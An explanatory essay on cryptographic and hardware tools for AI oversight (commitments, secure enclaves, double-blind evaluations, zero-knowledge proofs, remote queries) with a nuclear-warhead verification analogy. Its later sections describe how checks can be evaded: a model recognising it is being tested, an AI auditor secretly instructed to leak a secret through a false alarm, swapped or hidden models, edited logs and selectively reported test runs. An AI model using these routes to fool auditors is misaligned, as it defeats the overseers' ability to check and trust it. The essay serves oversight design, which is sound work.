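A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. It relies on a hash function, which computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from any file. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file, or find a second file with the same hash. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash.

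Take the developer whose model completed 48 of 100 dangerous tasks, just below its threshold of 50. It doesn't want to publish the score yet, but it could commit to it:

1. It generates a long random value and keeps it private.
2. It writes the score and the random value in a file, and publishes the file's hash.
3. Six months later it gives the file to an auditor, who computes the hash and compares it with the published one.

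If the two hashes match, the auditor knows that the developer had recorded a score of 48 by the day the hash appeared and has not changed it since. Without the random value in the file, a rival could hash every possible score from 0 to 100 in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. Adding a random value of 64 characters creates far too many possibilities to try.

Until the developer opens the file, the result is a shallow secret, because outsiders know that it exists but not what it is. A commitment takes almost no effort to make, but the auditor still has to trust that the score was true when the developer recorded it. The developer could also commit to several answers. For example, a manager who had measured her company's speed-up in three ways could commit to 1.97, 2.05 and 2.3 in separate files and later open only the first. An overseer can prevent this by requiring the developer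 to number its commitments and to open or explain every one.

Anthropic already uses commitments for software flaws that its models find. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, and it knew of fixes for only 629, so publishing all the details would have helped attackers. Its public ledger listed 7,349 hashes, one for each flaw it had reported or planned to report. When the disclosure period for a flaw ends, Anthropic publishes the details and readers can check them against the hash. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list with a note, so the company cannot quietly drop a finding. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash.

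Regulators could easily use the same method. California requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their safety documents for five years. If developers also had to publish a hash of that text, an official who subpoenaed it in the fourth year could tell whether anyone had edited it since.

### A private test on a private model

With a commitment, somebody eventually has to see the original. An evaluator with a held-out test may want to run it now without showing the developer the questions, while the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. They can put both in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. The chip also issues an attestation, a signed hash of the software running in the enclave, which each side can compare with the software it agreed to.

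Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its own models this way. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second private test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

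1. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks for the attestation and checks it.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its prompts, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Either may black out parts of its code if the software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
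5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they have agreed should receive it.

The enclave can be set to release only a total score. In this pilot, AVERI's staff received the model's answers and graded them, so they learned somewhat more. They never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for the exchange.

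Breaking an enclave's protection would normally require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude. In this pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it from open-source parts was too much work for the project, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only permitted functions. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps, and AVERI knew about the proprietary code when it accepted the arrangement. The pilot shows that two organisations are willing to put real secrets into an enclave. It is weaker evidence that an evaluator could use one to protect itself from a developer that wanted to cheat. The report gives no scores or running times.

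Another trial gives a better idea of how long the procedure takes. In 2024 Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, rehearsed it with Anthropic and what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2 and five rows of public biology data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers needed 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

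In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave with no graphics processor and had to compress their model, a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so an auditor who tests a compressed copy may misjudge the original.

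Newer chips have removed most of this penalty. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports an experiment by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters. On eight graphics processors, the enclave slowed ordinary use of the model by 6.7%, and by 33.4% when the researchers also recorded the model's internal activity, which can reveal problems that its answers do not. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, so they have an interest in low figures. But even a third more computing time costs little compared with training a leading model.

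An evaluator who can record a model's internal activity may also be able to take trade secrets out with the results. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore proposes controls on what leaves the enclave. The largest models run on many machines at once, and Trask and colleagues say that testing them will require enclaves that span a whole cluster. They plan to try this next.

Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the security firm found in one such system, eight of them serious. For example, the system loaded some settings after the chip had computed its attestation. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to load harmful code while the attestation still looked correct.

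### What warhead inspectors worked out

Nuclear inspectors similarly need to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead when its owner will not let them learn how it is built. Earlier proposals relied on an "information barrier", an electronic system that takes the measurements and hides them from the inspectors. Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, warned that such systems, like enclaves, are at risk of tampering and snooping. They designed a test in which the equipment never records the secret.

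The test compares an object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. A machine fires neutrons through each object at a grid of detectors. The material in the way determines how many reach each detector. Suppose 1,800 neutrons reach one detector behind a genuine warhead. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads that detector with a count of 3,200, which brings the total to 5,000. It loads every other detector with whatever count will also bring the total to 5,000. A genuine warhead therefore produces the same count everywhere, apart from random variation, and the inspectors see a blank image. If someone has removed material from the warhead and 2,300 neutrons reach the first detector instead of 1,800, it shows 5,500.

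An owner with a fake could load the detectors to suit it. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which object. If the owner has loaded one set for the fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of putting that set behind the genuine reference, where the image will not be blank. The chance of the fake passing five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence after those rounds at 95%.

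The 2014 results came from calculations, but a team led by Sébastien Philippe has since compared real objects this way, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

### Proving what a model did

A zero-knowledge proof applies the same idea to a calculation. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. The evaluator supplies test questions, and the developer runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produced those answers. One common method turns the calculation into a large set of equations and lets the evaluator check them at random points, which would almost certainly expose a false result.

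The evaluator learns that the answers came from that model, and learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal. She doesn't have to trust the developer, a chip maker or a cloud provider if the mathematics is sound and the software implements it correctly.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a model with private weights achieved a stated score on public questions. The developer has to see the questions to compute the proof and could train its next model on them, so this method doesn't suit a held-out test that the evaluator wants to reuse. But the evaluator could write new questions for each model and send them only after the developer has committed to the weights, when it is too late to train that model on them.

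The main obstacle has been the time it takes to generate a proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose method that needed about 44 minutes per token on a seven-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a specialised system, took 388 seconds to prove one complete run of a model that size, and that the verifier needed about two seconds to check the proof.

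Proofs have become much faster since then. *Sable* (2026) presents a new proof system of the same name and compares proving times in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds on a model with 13 billion parameters. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on one with 32 billion, partly because it runs on better hardware. At those rates, proving 100,000 tokens of test answers would take about 11 hours with zkLLM and the smaller model, and 26 to 40 minutes with Sable and the larger one.

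Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, so a developer could not use it to protect a secret model. Another system, FlashProve, does hide them. It needs 0.56 picoseconds on a much larger model, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. But that figure is for texts of about 1,000 tokens, and longer texts take more time per token. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long, so proofs are currently much better suited to short test answers than to the work of agents.

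*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a shortcut in which the verifier checks only a random sample of the calculation. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the developer has to reveal the sampled weights. This might suit a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, though it is less suitable for a developer whose weights would be dangerous if misused.

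Researchers are also working on proofs of how a developer trained a model, which could one day show whether the developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long these proofs would take for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up the times for separate operations, not by proving a complete training run.

### Remote access under agreed rules

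Many of an overseer's questions are about a company's records. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes software with which a researcher proposes a question from outside and the owner of the model approves it. Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a human expert reviews changes to a developer's training code. The developer has a log of 40,000 changes, which would show a rival what it is working on. They could proceed as follows:

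1. The developer supplies a mock log with the same columns and invented entries.
2. An official writes a short program that counts the reviewed changes, and tests it on the mock log.
3. The developer reads the program, confirms that it returns only a percentage, and approves it.
4. The program runs on the real log, and the official receives one number, say 83%.

The rest of the log stays hidden. The check mostly takes staff time, as it did in the 2024 rehearsal. The official has to trust that the log is complete and genuine. An enclave would not help, because it proves only that the agreed program ran on whatever data the developer supplied. A daily commitment, in which the developer publishes a hash of the log every evening, would help a little, because the developer could not rewrite last month's entries after hearing the question.

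The developer can also refuse to run a program. An official who knows that it refused 12 of 40 requests, and can read its reasons, at least knows which refusals to challenge. That knowledge is more useful if she has the power to overrule the developer.

Answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when someone combines them. If one query shows that ten employees reported an average speed-up of 12 times, and a second shows that nine of them averaged 10, the tenth must have reported 30. The usual defence is to limit the number of queries or to add a little random noise to each answer, though noise makes the answers less precise.

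Remote access could have helped readers check the acceleration estimate in METR's report, which depended heavily on how METR built its benchmark index. Other researchers could have submitted their own versions of the index, and Anthropic could have run them on the hidden results and released only the acceleration factor each produced. Researchers could not have checked METR's interviews this way, because no program can decide which employees understood the causes best.

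### What still needs inspectors, records and witnesses

An evaluator can prove that a model completed only 12 of 100 dangerous tasks and still learn little about how dangerous the model is, if the tasks were badly chosen or the model recognised that it was being tested. Judging a test takes experts who can read the questions and compare the results with how the model behaves in ordinary work, which is one reason to have embedded evaluators.

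The two sides must also agree on what to compute. *Auditor in a box*, a LessWrong post, notes that this problem remains however much they trust each other, and so does the question of what happens when the box gets a wrong answer. A commenter on the post describes how an AI auditor that reads a company's secrets could leak one of them. Someone might secretly instruct it to raise a false alarm if the company uses a certain training technique and to report no problem otherwise. The false alarm would be overturned on appeal, but it would already have revealed that the company uses the technique. The commenter suggests using five auditors from five countries and releasing only what a majority of them report.

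None of the tests described so far proves that the tested model is the one in use. Schnabl and colleagues designed a partial remedy, in which a customer's session also runs in an enclave. The enclave computes the model's hash, looks for a matching audit in a public log and stops if it doesn't find one. This protects that customer, but the developer's own staff could still use a different model on another machine. To detect this, inspectors would have to visit the data centre, choose machines at random and compare the models running on them with the audited one.

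Warhead inspectors have the same problem with their reference object. If they accept a dummy as the reference, every identical dummy will pass. They could reduce the risk by choosing the reference at random from warheads already mounted on missiles. Similarly, an AI evaluator could test a model taken from the machines that staff use every day, instead of a copy the developer has prepared.

No proof about one model can show that the developer has no others, just as confirming one warhead cannot show that a country has none hidden elsewhere. Records of computing use are more helpful for detecting undisclosed models, because training or running a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. If a developer has 100,000 chips and its declared models account for 70,000, an official can ask what the rest were doing. There may be an innocent explanation, since some chips will be idle and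 others will be running small experiments. Where possible, the records should come from a cloud provider or an electricity meter, because a developer that hides a model could also edit its own logs. Even accurate records would not show whether staff were using a declared model for an undeclared purpose.

Officials can't detect some omissions from the records they would think to request. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test and a team runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is 88%. The team could then commit to a passing result and prove that the model produced it, and both the commitment and the proof would be valid even though the team left out the failures. An employee who saw the failures could tell an auditor, but California's new law might not protect her if she works outside the risk team.
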